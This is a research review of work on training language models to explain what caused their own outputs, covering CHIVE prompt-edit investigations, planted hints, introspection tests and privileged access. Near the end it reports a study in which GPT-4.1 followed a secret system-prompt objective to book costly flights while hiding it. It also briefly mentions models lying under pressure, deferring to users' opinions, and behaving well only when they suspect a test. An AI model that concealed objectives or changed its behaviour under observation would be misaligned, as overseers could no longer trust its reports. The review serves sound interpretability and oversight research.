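Renaming either parameter removes most of the errors, so Gemma seems to treat the two numbers as limits mainly when both names suggest limits. The last row rules out the rest of the script as the cause. A typical hint experiment tests one deletion per question, while this investigation compared several possible causes of the same mistake.

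The causes also vary much more than planted hints do. In another investigation, a model invented a file name because a system prompt required it to reply with "NO other text". In a third, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love".

Each investigation for the training data cost about $0.90 in fees for the Claude models. Each one for the test data cost about $1.90, because the agent ran more experiments and sampled 30 responses per experiment instead of 10. The 28,330 training investigations of Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000, not counting running Qwen3-8B itself. A label in the hint setting costs far less.

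### Two kinds of training data

For the main experiments, Karvonen and colleagues turned the investigations into yes-or-no questions. Each question contains a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. As with their hint labels, a claim is true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and they discarded the rest. Renaming both parameters of randomNum lowered the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are plausible too, because each describes an edit the agent had considered worth trying.

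Each training question contains one of the model's own conversations, followed by a description of the behaviour, the behaviour's original frequency and the edit. The model has to reply "Yes" or "No" immediately. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 questions and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 40,368, with equal numbers of true and false claims. Some of the true/false labels are probably wrong, since a frequency measured from ten responses can easily shift by 20 percentage points by chance.

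The other kind of training data pairs an open question about why the model behaved as it did with the agent's report, which the model learns to reproduce. The report lists the causes, the experiments supporting each one, and the explanations the experiments ruled out. Such reports could reveal causes nobody had thought to ask about, but they are less reliable as training data. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they used only the measured effects of edits as labels for testing.

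### Predicting the effect of planted hints

The researchers tested the models on Reddit posts followed by the user's opinion, and on MMLU questions with cues from Hase and Potts. Both test sets were balanced, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same questions without training on the data. The table shows accuracies calculated from the published error rates.

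| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Accuracy rose in all four cases, but by very different amounts. On the Reddit posts, the trained Qwen3-8B detected 82% of the real influences and wrongly claimed influence on only 9% of the other items. On MMLU it detected 83%, but wrongly claimed influence on 53% of the other items. The larger model almost never claimed an influence that was absent, but it detected only 11% of the real influences on the Reddit posts and 45% on MMLU.

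Karvonen and colleagues write that the trained models approach or match Opus. In accuracy, Qwen3-8B beat Opus on the Reddit posts, but Opus was ahead by 7.5 to 17.5 points on the other three tests. AUROC rose for both models. The researchers note that the larger model's AUROC is much better than its accuracy suggests, because it gives "Yes" a higher probability on the right items but still usually prints "No". Its training questions were half true and half false, so what it learned about how often to say "Yes" did not carry over to hints. A developer could correct this by lowering the probability that counts as a "Yes", but would need some labelled hints to choose the cut-off.

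### Predicting the effect of edits in new investigations

The researchers also tested the models on investigations held out of the training data. Some came from WildChat and others from PETRI, a tool in which one model plays the user and steers another through scenarios designed to reveal unsafe behaviour. Both trained models improved substantially, and on every set their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus's. On WildChat, Qwen3-8B scored 0.001 below Opus and the larger model scored 0.013 above it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

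Filters removed vague explanations, edits that changed more than one thing, and results that another agent could not reproduce from these sets. Without the filters, the trained models were ahead of Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. Their advantage came mainly from behaviours with vague causes, where Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.822 for Opus, and the larger model reached 0.852 against 0.811.

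The trained models may have learnt habits of the model under study that Opus cannot infer from one conversation. They may also have learnt how the researchers chose the labels. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of responses, an edit that eliminates it changes its frequency by 40 points, which falls in the range the researchers discarded. A true claim about this behaviour must therefore describe an edit that makes it much more common, and such claims are probably rare. After thousands of examples, a model could learn that the answer is usually "No" when a behaviour's starting frequency is low. Opus would have no reason to expect this, because the question mentions only the 30-point threshold.

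The PETRI results cover new kinds of conversation and behaviour, so they show transfer beyond the source of the training data. However, the same pipeline found the behaviours, chose the edits and wrote the questions.

### How new the hint setting was

A planted hint differs from most of the causes in the training data, and choosing an option or judging a Reddit poster differs from most of the behaviours. These differences are larger than in earlier tests, where a model trained on some hints had to recognise others. But the researchers let the models answer the exam questions with a short explanation instead of a single letter, so that the transcripts would resemble the training data. They also put each hint into the same question template as in training, with the removal of the hint as the edit, so the result doesn't show whether a model that can answer these questions would mention the hint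 when asked an open question.

The transfer was also from varied training data to a narrow test. Karvonen and colleagues write in their summary that the models saw no hint data during training. But people in real conversations often express opinions and make suggestions. In one WildChat prompt, the user called Woodrow Wilson "the world's first fascist dictator", and Qwen3-8B still portrayed him as seeking peace in 29 of 30 responses. That investigation was not part of this training, because it used a version of the model that reasons before it answers. The training data could, however, contain similar cases, in which the agent tested whether a user's claim affected the response. If so, the planted opinions would be an artificial version of something the models had already practised.

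On MMLU, a correct answer is also evidence that the hint did not matter, especially for the larger model. Karvonen and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B rarely gives a consistently wrong answer to an MMLU question without a hint. Nearly all of its negative items must therefore have correct answers, while most of its positive items must have wrong ones. A reader who knows the subject could score close to 100% by assuming that the hint mattered whenever the answer is wrong.

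This makes the larger model's result look less impressive. Qwen3.5-397B can answer most of the questions correctly without a hint, yet after training it still missed more than half of the cases in which a hint had changed its answer. The rule is less reliable for Qwen3-8B, which makes more mistakes of its own. It doesn't apply directly to the Reddit posts, although a post that clearly favours one verdict gives a similar clue.

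Karvonen and colleagues' claim to be first depends on how different a test must be from the training to count as a new setting. In December 2025, Doi and colleagues trained a model to name the most influential word in tweets and found smaller gains on sentence pairs and news headlines, which it had not been trained on. In that work, which Karvonen and colleagues do not cite, the cause was always a word and the output was always a category, so their claim holds if both the kind of cause and the kind of behaviour have to be new.

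### Learning from a stronger model

Opus 4.6 is much more capable than Qwen3-8B, so the small model's improvement might come from learning what Opus knows, a process called distillation. Developers of the most capable models would also have no stronger model to use as the investigator. For both reasons, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself.

This answers the concern only for the larger model, which gained 5.5 points on the Reddit posts and 13 on MMLU. Qwen3-8B gained 36.5 points on the Reddit posts and 15 on MMLU after training on investigations by Opus. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that Opus caused the larger gains. A better test would be to train Qwen3-8B on its own investigations.

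Even so, distillation probably plays a small part in the yes-or-no training. The model learns to produce only "Yes" or "No", and the measured effect of the edit determines which is correct, regardless of Opus's judgement. Opus affects the data mainly through its choice of behaviours and edits. Distillation is a much greater concern with open-ended explanations, because Qwen3-8B learns to write what Opus wrote.

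### Open-ended explanations

The researchers tested the models trained on open-ended explanations by asking them why they had given their answers to the hint questions. A judge then checked whether each explanation attributed the answer to the hint, which was correct for positive items and incorrect for negative ones. Opus answered the same question about the model under study.

| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
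|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit | 50.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 54.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit | 50.0% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU | 67.5% | 70.5% | 77.5% |

Averaged over the two tests, the larger model's score rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller one's did not improve. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion in its explanations of Reddit verdicts. Afterwards it named the opinion as a cause on 84% of the positive items and 82% of the negative ones, so it had not learnt to tell when the opinion mattered.

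Karvonen and colleagues write that the larger model reached the level of Opus, which averaged 64%. That comparison depends on the Reddit posts, where Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion and so scored 50%. On MMLU, Opus was 7 points ahead. Nearly all of the larger model's improvement also came from the Reddit posts.

Prediction clearly worked better than explanation for Qwen3-8B, which averaged about 76% on the yes-or-no questions and 51% on the open ones. The difference is less clear for the larger model, whose accuracy rose by about 9 points in both formats and ended slightly higher on the open questions, at 68% against 64%. This model does better in the yes-or-no format when measured by how well it ranks the items, which its printed answers do not show.

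The researchers also tested whether open-ended explanations help a simulator predict the effects of edits in new investigations. They compared the predictions of five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, with and without the explanation. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

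A trained model often names a specific edit and confidently predicts its effect, but the prediction is frequently wrong. A weak simulator can infer so little from the conversation alone that even an unreliable explanation can improve its guesses, but a strong simulator may abandon a good prediction for a worse one. The same presumably applies to human readers, so the explanations could do the most harm to people who already understand the model well.

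Karvonen and colleagues argue that these tests may underestimate what the models learnt. The training conversations are long and contain several plausible causes, whereas a hint question is short and contains one conspicuous cue. An explanation of a long conversation can also be correct without mentioning the edit the simulator is asked about. On investigations with a single clear trigger, all the trained models mentioned the trigger more often than before training. They treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the correct answers.

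### Explanations of simpler decisions

Research on untrained models has produced more encouraging results. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, researchers asked 18 models to make binary decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or which group a driverless car should hit. Predictors then used the models' explanations to guess their decisions on 7,000 related cases, most of which came from real records that differed in at most two features. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

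NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%. The 18 models' explanations had NSGs between 11% and 37% and raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

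A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that self-explanations draw on privileged access. But the other models had not trained on records of the first model's decisions, so this is a weaker test than one in which both have seen the same data.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but the model swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

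Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results differ because the tasks are different. A patient's record has a short list of features, and an explanation that names the important ones can help with any similar patient. In an open-ended conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause of the model's behaviour. The choice of cases probably matters too, because CHIVE searches for behaviour that surprises another model, and the most plausible explanation of such behaviour is more likely to be wrong. So untrained models can explain routine decisions usefully and still fail to explain their own unexpected mistakes.

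### Conflicting evidence on privileged access

To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 yes-or-no questions about Qwen's behaviour, and separately trained both on questions about Llama's. Neither model was better than the other at predicting how edits would affect its own behaviour. All four trained models approached or matched Opus.

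This contrasts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, in which Qwen3-8B was clearly better than the same Llama model at explaining how hints affected Qwen3-8B's answers. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, and point out that Binder and colleagues found none in the hint setting with a different pair of models. Alternatively, models may benefit from privileged information only after learning how the target generally behaves, which takes more data when its behaviours are varied.

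The length of the responses is another possible explanation. A model may be able to simulate itself when the answer is a single letter, but a response to a WildChat prompt can be up to 500 tokens long, and predicting immediately how an edit would change it is much harder.

Some of the behaviours may also involve no process that a model could usefully observe. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering was asked to choose from a list of 14 shows. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show came first, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. In its reasoning, it gave the show's popularity as the reason for its choice. A reader of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum post that announced CHIVE, suggested that such behaviours may reflect correlations in the training data, since most lists of shows probably start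 with the best one. If so, another model could learn the pattern from the same examples.

The reader was responding to a related finding by Karvonen and colleagues, who had given Opus three tools for reading a model's internal activations. None improved its predictions. For Gemma 3 27B, Opus's AUROC was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. A co-author commented that the test favours methods that use only inputs and outputs, because every cause in it is an editable part of the prompt. He expected internal evidence to be more useful when the cause can't be edited this way, for example when a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested.

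*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a follow-up from November 2026, did find a large advantage for the model's own reports. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its behaviour in a separate role called the observer, which reads the whole conversation and describes the assistant in the third person. They first trained it on ordinary examples, such as predicting what the assistant would do next. They then used reinforcement learning with multiple-choice questions and questions about the effects of edits, which they produced with the CHIVE method.

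On five tests outside its training, including lying under pressure and deferring to users' opinions on Reddit posts, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen3.6-27B reached only 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, so the two larger models may have learnt poorly from the data. In that case, their low scores would exaggerate the observer's advantage. The researchers also studied only one target model, so they could not check whether another model would have the same advantage if it were the target.

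The follow-up is not a replication of the CHIVE result. The observer had already reached an AUROC of 0.904 after the first stage of training, before it saw any questions about edits, so those questions can have contributed little to the final 0.907. Reinforcement learning helped more when the observer reasoned before answering, raising its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823. But the researchers used the two types of question together, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the questions about edits.

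## Why transfer to a new setting has been rare

The table lists the main training experiments, roughly in order of how much of the test was new, so that readers can judge whether earlier gains were as narrow as Karvonen and colleagues claim.

| Work | Source of the labels | Form of explanation | New in the test | Did the gain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* | True positions of objects | Messages to itself | Only new episodes of the same task | Yes |
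| Hase and colleagues | Human explanations and a simulator | Free text | Questions | Mostly no |
| Li, Guo and colleagues (hints) | The model's answers with and without a hint | Fixed sentence | Questions | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | The original model's outputs with and without a cue | Fixed sentence | Questions, and changes in the model's behaviour | Yes |
| Turpin and colleagues | Edited reasoning | Chain of thought | Cues | In part |
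| Hase and Potts | A simulator's predictions | Chain of thought | Cues | Yes for recommendations; warnings barely improved even with familiar cues |
| Chua and colleagues | The model's responses without a cue | Chain of thought | Cues and datasets | Most cues had less effect, but the model rarely admitted them |
| Cheah, Siegel and colleagues | Effects of inserted text | Free text | Datasets, or the kind of insertion | For opinions on new datasets; little between kinds |
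| Chen and colleagues | Answers written by another model | Free text | Datasets | Yes, by about 3 points |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights trained into the model | Five numbers | Decisions, and preferences nobody had instilled | Yes |
| Doi and colleagues | Effects of deleting each word | One word or an edited sentence | Classification tasks | About half when naming words; poor otherwise |
| Binder and colleagues | The model's own answers | One property of an answer | Similar datasets, then hints | Yes on the datasets, no on hints |
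| Karvonen and colleagues | Measured effects of prompt edits | "Yes" or "No", or an open report | Kind of cause and kind of behaviour | Unevenly for yes/no; only the larger model for open reports |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | The assistant's behaviour, then effects of edits | Answers in a separate observer role | Several kinds of behaviour | High scores, mostly reached before training on edits |

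### What counts as a new setting

The experiments with planted cues were indeed narrow. Researchers changed the questions, the wording of the cue or the dataset, but the cause was still text they had inserted, and the behaviour was usually a choice between a few options.

However, Karvonen and colleagues make their claim about all training for causal self-report, and they do not cite three results from outside the hint setting that could contradict it.

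The oldest possible example is explanation-consistency finetuning, which improved consistency scores on seven unseen datasets in 2024. It counts as an earlier transfer only if new subject matter makes a new setting and if consistency between answers is a good enough substitute for identifying a cause. Chen and colleagues found that consistency on the unseen datasets rose by nearly 6% in relative terms for correct answers and by about 1% for incorrect ones, so the method helps least with explaining mistakes.

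Plunkett and colleagues have better evidence of transfer, because their models improved at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them, and an accurate report of a preference can be used to predict which edits would change a choice. But the causes were still numerical attributes named in the prompt, and the behaviour was still a choice between two options. The researchers claim only that the training generalises "to at least some degree".

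The experiment by Doi and colleagues is the next strongest example of transfer. Their model had to find the influential word itself, and they checked its answer by editing the input. When a model trained on tweets has to explain how it classified news headlines, the labels change from moods to topics, and different words matter. But the cause is still a single word, and the behaviour is still assigning a label. The gains were also only 4 to 7 points, from one run.

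The date of the first transfer to a new setting therefore depends on what counts as new. It is 2024 if a new subject is enough, and 2025 if the kind of decision or classification must be new. If the kind of cause and the kind of behaviour must both be new, the first clear case is from Karvonen and colleagues in August 2026. If the model must also answer a kind of question it was not trained on, no experiment up to that date qualifies.

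The most useful definition of a new setting requires both the kind of cause and the kind of behaviour to be new. People who want an explanation of a model's behaviour usually don't know what kind of cause they are looking for, and the behaviour that surprised them may be nothing like an exam answer.

### How the hint setting became standard

Karvonen and colleagues cite Turpin's 2023 paper for the hint setting. Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman wrote that paper, and all four also co-wrote the paper on bias-augmented consistency training. Turpin and Michael co-wrote the paper on verbalization fine-tuning. Turpin and Perez worked with Binder on self-prediction, where a hint experiment was one of the tests of transfer.

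Another group, at MIT, also reused the design. Zifan Carl Guo, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas helped write both *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* and the later paper on introspective coupling. The later paper reuses a question from the earlier one, "If the hint were removed how would the assistant answer change?", almost word for word, with "cue" in place of "hint".

Different research groups have also reused the same materials. Hase and Potts, Karvonen and colleagues, and both MIT papers all used MMLU questions with planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues took five types of cue from Hase and Potts. A Stanford professor's opinion appears as a cue in Binder's experiments, in verbalization fine-tuning and in CHIVE's hint test. Guo's group and Karvonen's group both used posts from the same Reddit forum, which Karvonen's group took from Scruples, a 2021 collection of moral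 judgements.

This reuse makes methods easier to compare, but it also means that several successes that look separate depend on similar questions and cues. We can't tell from citations and author lists why researchers chose the design. Doi and colleagues knew about it, since they cite Turpin's 2023 paper, but they instead measured the influence of ordinary words already in the text.

### The cost of finding natural causes

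Labelling natural behaviour takes far more money and manual work than labelling planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues report that choosing which behaviours to investigate took the most manual effort of any stage in building CHIVE. Given only a written rubric, the screening model picked behaviours that were uninteresting and too similar to one another, so the researchers revised its instructions many times by hand and assembled 185 examples to guide it.

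Many of the resulting claims were still unsuitable for a clean test. The WildChat investigations of Qwen3.5-397B produced 3,972 claims about the effects of edits, but 1,076 of them remained after filtering and balancing.

Guessing the cause of a model's behaviour can be easy, but confirming it takes more work. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without revealing the causes, which three of the team had reported in an earlier paper with other researchers. For every behaviour, each model included the reported cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. An investigator still has to run experiments to tell the right guess from plausible wrong ones.

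Cost is a good explanation for why researchers trained models on hints, but a weaker one for why so few tested those models on anything else, because a test set can be much smaller than a training set. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation runs cost about $3,300 in fees for the Claude models and produced 1,700 to 2,000 verified investigations. They report that Qwen3.5-397B can investigate for less than a tenth of Opus's cost, although their appendix gives no figure for Qwen's self-investigations because they ran it on their own servers.

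Researchers also had alternatives to planted cues that took fewer resources. Doi and colleagues labelled tens of thousands of short texts by deleting one word at a time, and Plunkett and colleagues trained known preferences into their models. These methods work only for simple causes, but they show that a shortage of labels did not force everyone to use planted cues.

### Shortcuts with one cue and one behaviour

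A prompt in the hint setting usually contains one obvious suggestion, and the model gives one short answer. The model can therefore learn to name the suggestion as the cause whenever the two match. This rule is useless in a long conversation that contains no suggestion, or one that contains ten details that could each have affected the answer.

Hase and Potts's failure with warnings supports this explanation, as does the weak transfer Cheah, Siegel and colleagues found between opinions and random words.

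But the low rate of false claims in Hase and Potts's SNLI experiment is evidence that models can learn more than this rule. The rule is also useless in Karvonen and colleagues' hint test, where every answer agrees with the cue.

Models may instead work out what they would answer without the hint, which is a sound way to predict the effect of an edit. This is difficult when the response is long or the question doesn't identify the text to ignore. So a model that has learnt a useful skill could still fail to transfer it because the new task is harder.

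A related problem is that a model's report on an internal signal can be correct even though the model did not derive it from that signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this a "causal bypass" and proposes intervening on the model during training to make it less common.

### Labels that hardly vary

Training teaches a model little about causes if almost every example has the same correct reply, as Guo and colleagues found with refusals.

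Multiple-choice exams create a similar difficulty as models improve. Researchers have often restricted hint tests to wrong answers, because a correct answer would reveal that the hint made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues could not do this because Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently. When it did, the official answer often appeared to be wrong.

This explains why some models fail to learn a task, but not why a model that learns one task then fails on another. Karvonen and colleagues' larger model learnt from balanced labels, yet it still answered "No" too often on hints. It also doesn't explain Hase and Potts's result with warnings, which had changed almost as many answers as recommendations had.

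### Learning a format for the reply

A model may also learn how to express an explanation without becoming better at identifying causes. Two earlier results are consistent with this. Models that Doi and colleagues trained in one style often failed to produce valid explanations in another, and the yes-or-no training by Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did not carry over to open explanations.

But the format can't explain all the gains, since Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations followed changes in its behaviour.

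Karvonen and colleagues also tried two formats for training open explanations, a short first-person paragraph and a long report of the causes and experiments. They thought writing the report might help the model reason before reaching its conclusion, but it gave no consistent advantage over the paragraph. Their yes/no questions about hints used the same template as training, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain the uneven results on that test.

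Format better explains why success on yes/no questions doesn't carry over to open questions than why training on hints hasn't led to success in other settings.

### Knowledge of behaviour without privileged access

Training might teach a model how it tends to behave without giving it privileged access to what caused a particular output. Its explanations would then be no better than those of another model trained on the same records, and they might fail when its behaviour was unlike those records. Experiments have produced different results on whether models have privileged access.

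| Work | What the models had to predict | Advantage over another model |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | About 13 to 17 points for three of four models |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | How removing a hint would change an answer | 25 points |
| Guo and colleagues | The same, after the model's behaviour had changed | About 10 points over a fresh copy of the original model |
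| Karvonen and colleagues | How an edit would change a longer response | None |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Several kinds of behaviour outside the training data | AUROC of 0.907, against 0.684 and 0.647 |

The finding of no privileged access that Karvonen and colleagues cite from Binder's group applies only to the hint setting. The trained GPT-4o scored no better than guessing there, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would have had an advantage if it had been able to do the task.

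Li's group and Karvonen's group compared the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their results directly conflict. Response length could explain the difference, and this explanation fits most of the results in the table. It doesn't fit the result for the model trained as an observer, although the models it beat may have learnt poorly from their training data.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides further evidence that models explain their own behaviour better than other models can. It reports a significant advantage even for the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering. Their advantage therefore cannot come from access to earlier reasoning, as it could for models that reason at length before they answer.

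Singh and colleagues argue that such advantages do not establish introspection. They draw a comparison with classifying a text's sentiment, which also uses a model's internal states but which nobody counts as introspection.

They also attribute the advantage that Li's group reported to the models' architecture. A model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. This explanation is convincing for the experiments in which the explainer received activations, since a closely related model described the target's features just as well as the target did. It is less convincing for the hint experiment, where both explainers read ordinary text.

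Singh and colleagues call the work by Plunkett's group the most carefully controlled positive result in this area. But they point out that Plunkett's group measured each model's preferences by estimating them from many of its choices, and anyone else who can see many of those choices could do the same. The models' access to their own preferences is therefore privileged only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation.

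*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that similarity between models largely explained one apparent advantage in self-report. It proposes testing instead whether a model's decision and its report share computational structure. The study of introspective coupling used activation patching for a test of this kind and found a connection between decision and report for hints.

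#### Tests that need no self-knowledge

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models need any internal information to pass existing introspection tests. In one test, researchers derive labels from a model's internal states as it reads descriptions of right and wrong actions. The model sees labelled examples in its prompt and has to label new ones. Llama 3.1 8B did well until Singh and colleagues changed the labels to no longer follow the sentences' meaning. Its accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. For another set of labels, simple classifiers that used only the input text did at least as well as the model.

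In a second test, a model must detect whether researchers have added a concept to its activations. Singh and colleagues included trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B often mistook these prompts for changes to its activations. Even when it could choose between the two explanations, it performed near chance. Its success in the original version could therefore have come from noticing that something was unusual.

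These experiments used models without self-explanation training, so they don't show that such training fails. But they are a reason to ask whether an observer who reads only the input and response could explain a model's behaviour as well as the model can. On Karvonen and colleagues' new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly reports that some standard tests of models that put internal states into words can be solved without access to those states.

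Karvonen and colleagues also looked for causal information in Gemma 3 27B's activations, using a tool that turns activations into text. They checked 479 claims about edits that did change the model's behaviour, and the tool's descriptions explicitly connected the edited text to the behaviour for only three. The activations may not contain the connection, or the tool may have missed it. If the activations don't contain it, even a model that could read its own activations perfectly would not find the cause there.

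Privileged access is not enough for transfer, and it may not be necessary. Binder's models had an advantage in predicting themselves, but their training did not transfer to hints. Karvonen's models improved on hints but showed no such advantage in a separate test. That test used new investigations instead of hints, so privileged access could still have helped with the hints. But a general picture of behaviour learnt from varied examples may be enough for some transfer.

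### How few experiments have tested it

Most of the experiments in the first table could not have found transfer to a new setting because they did not test for it. Li's group and Guo's group, for example, trained a separate model for each task and do not report testing any of them on another task.

In earlier attempts, Binder's group found no improvement on hints, and Hase and Potts mention a lack of transfer but give no results. This is too little evidence to conclude that training on hints cannot transfer.

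Researchers may also have tried such tests and left the failures out of their papers, which would make transfer look easier than it is. Hase and Potts mention their lack of transfer only among the limitations, so a less thorough paper might have omitted it.

### Admitting errors and hidden objectives

Other kinds of self-report have transferred much further. Li, Phuong and Tan (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes and found that it would then reveal secret objectives.

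The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In each of the 770 training conversations, the model gave one of these answers, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. Half of the conversations used incorrect answers. The researchers trained the model both to give these answers and to admit that they were wrong, so that it would learn to admit its own mistakes.

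They then tested it on tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. In one task, the user wanted flights for visitors to a conference, while a system prompt instructed the model to book only with American Airlines, even though this cost far more, and to keep this objective secret. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model directly whether it had a hidden objective.

Before training, the model always denied having a hidden objective, which gave an F1 score of 0. After training, the score was 0.98. The model claimed to have a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases where there was none, so it had not just learnt to admit to everything. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. It still pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before.

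This transfer has limits. The model was less forthcoming when asked whether its actions were harmful, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable without being clearly harmful. It also denied or refused more often when the researchers began with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

A likely reason for the wide transfer is that the secret objective was already in the model's prompt, so training only had to make the model more willing to disclose it. To explain what caused its output, a model must also know how that output would have differed without some part of the input, and the prompt does not contain that information.

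A model can reveal an objective without explaining what caused its actions. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the prompt contained a hidden objective, whether or not the model had achieved it. They also ran the tasks without the objective, but to check for false admissions rather than to find out which actions the objective had caused.

OpenAI's December 2025 work on confessions also concerns admissions. A model can truthfully confess to breaking an instruction without identifying what in the input caused the violation or which edit would have prevented it.
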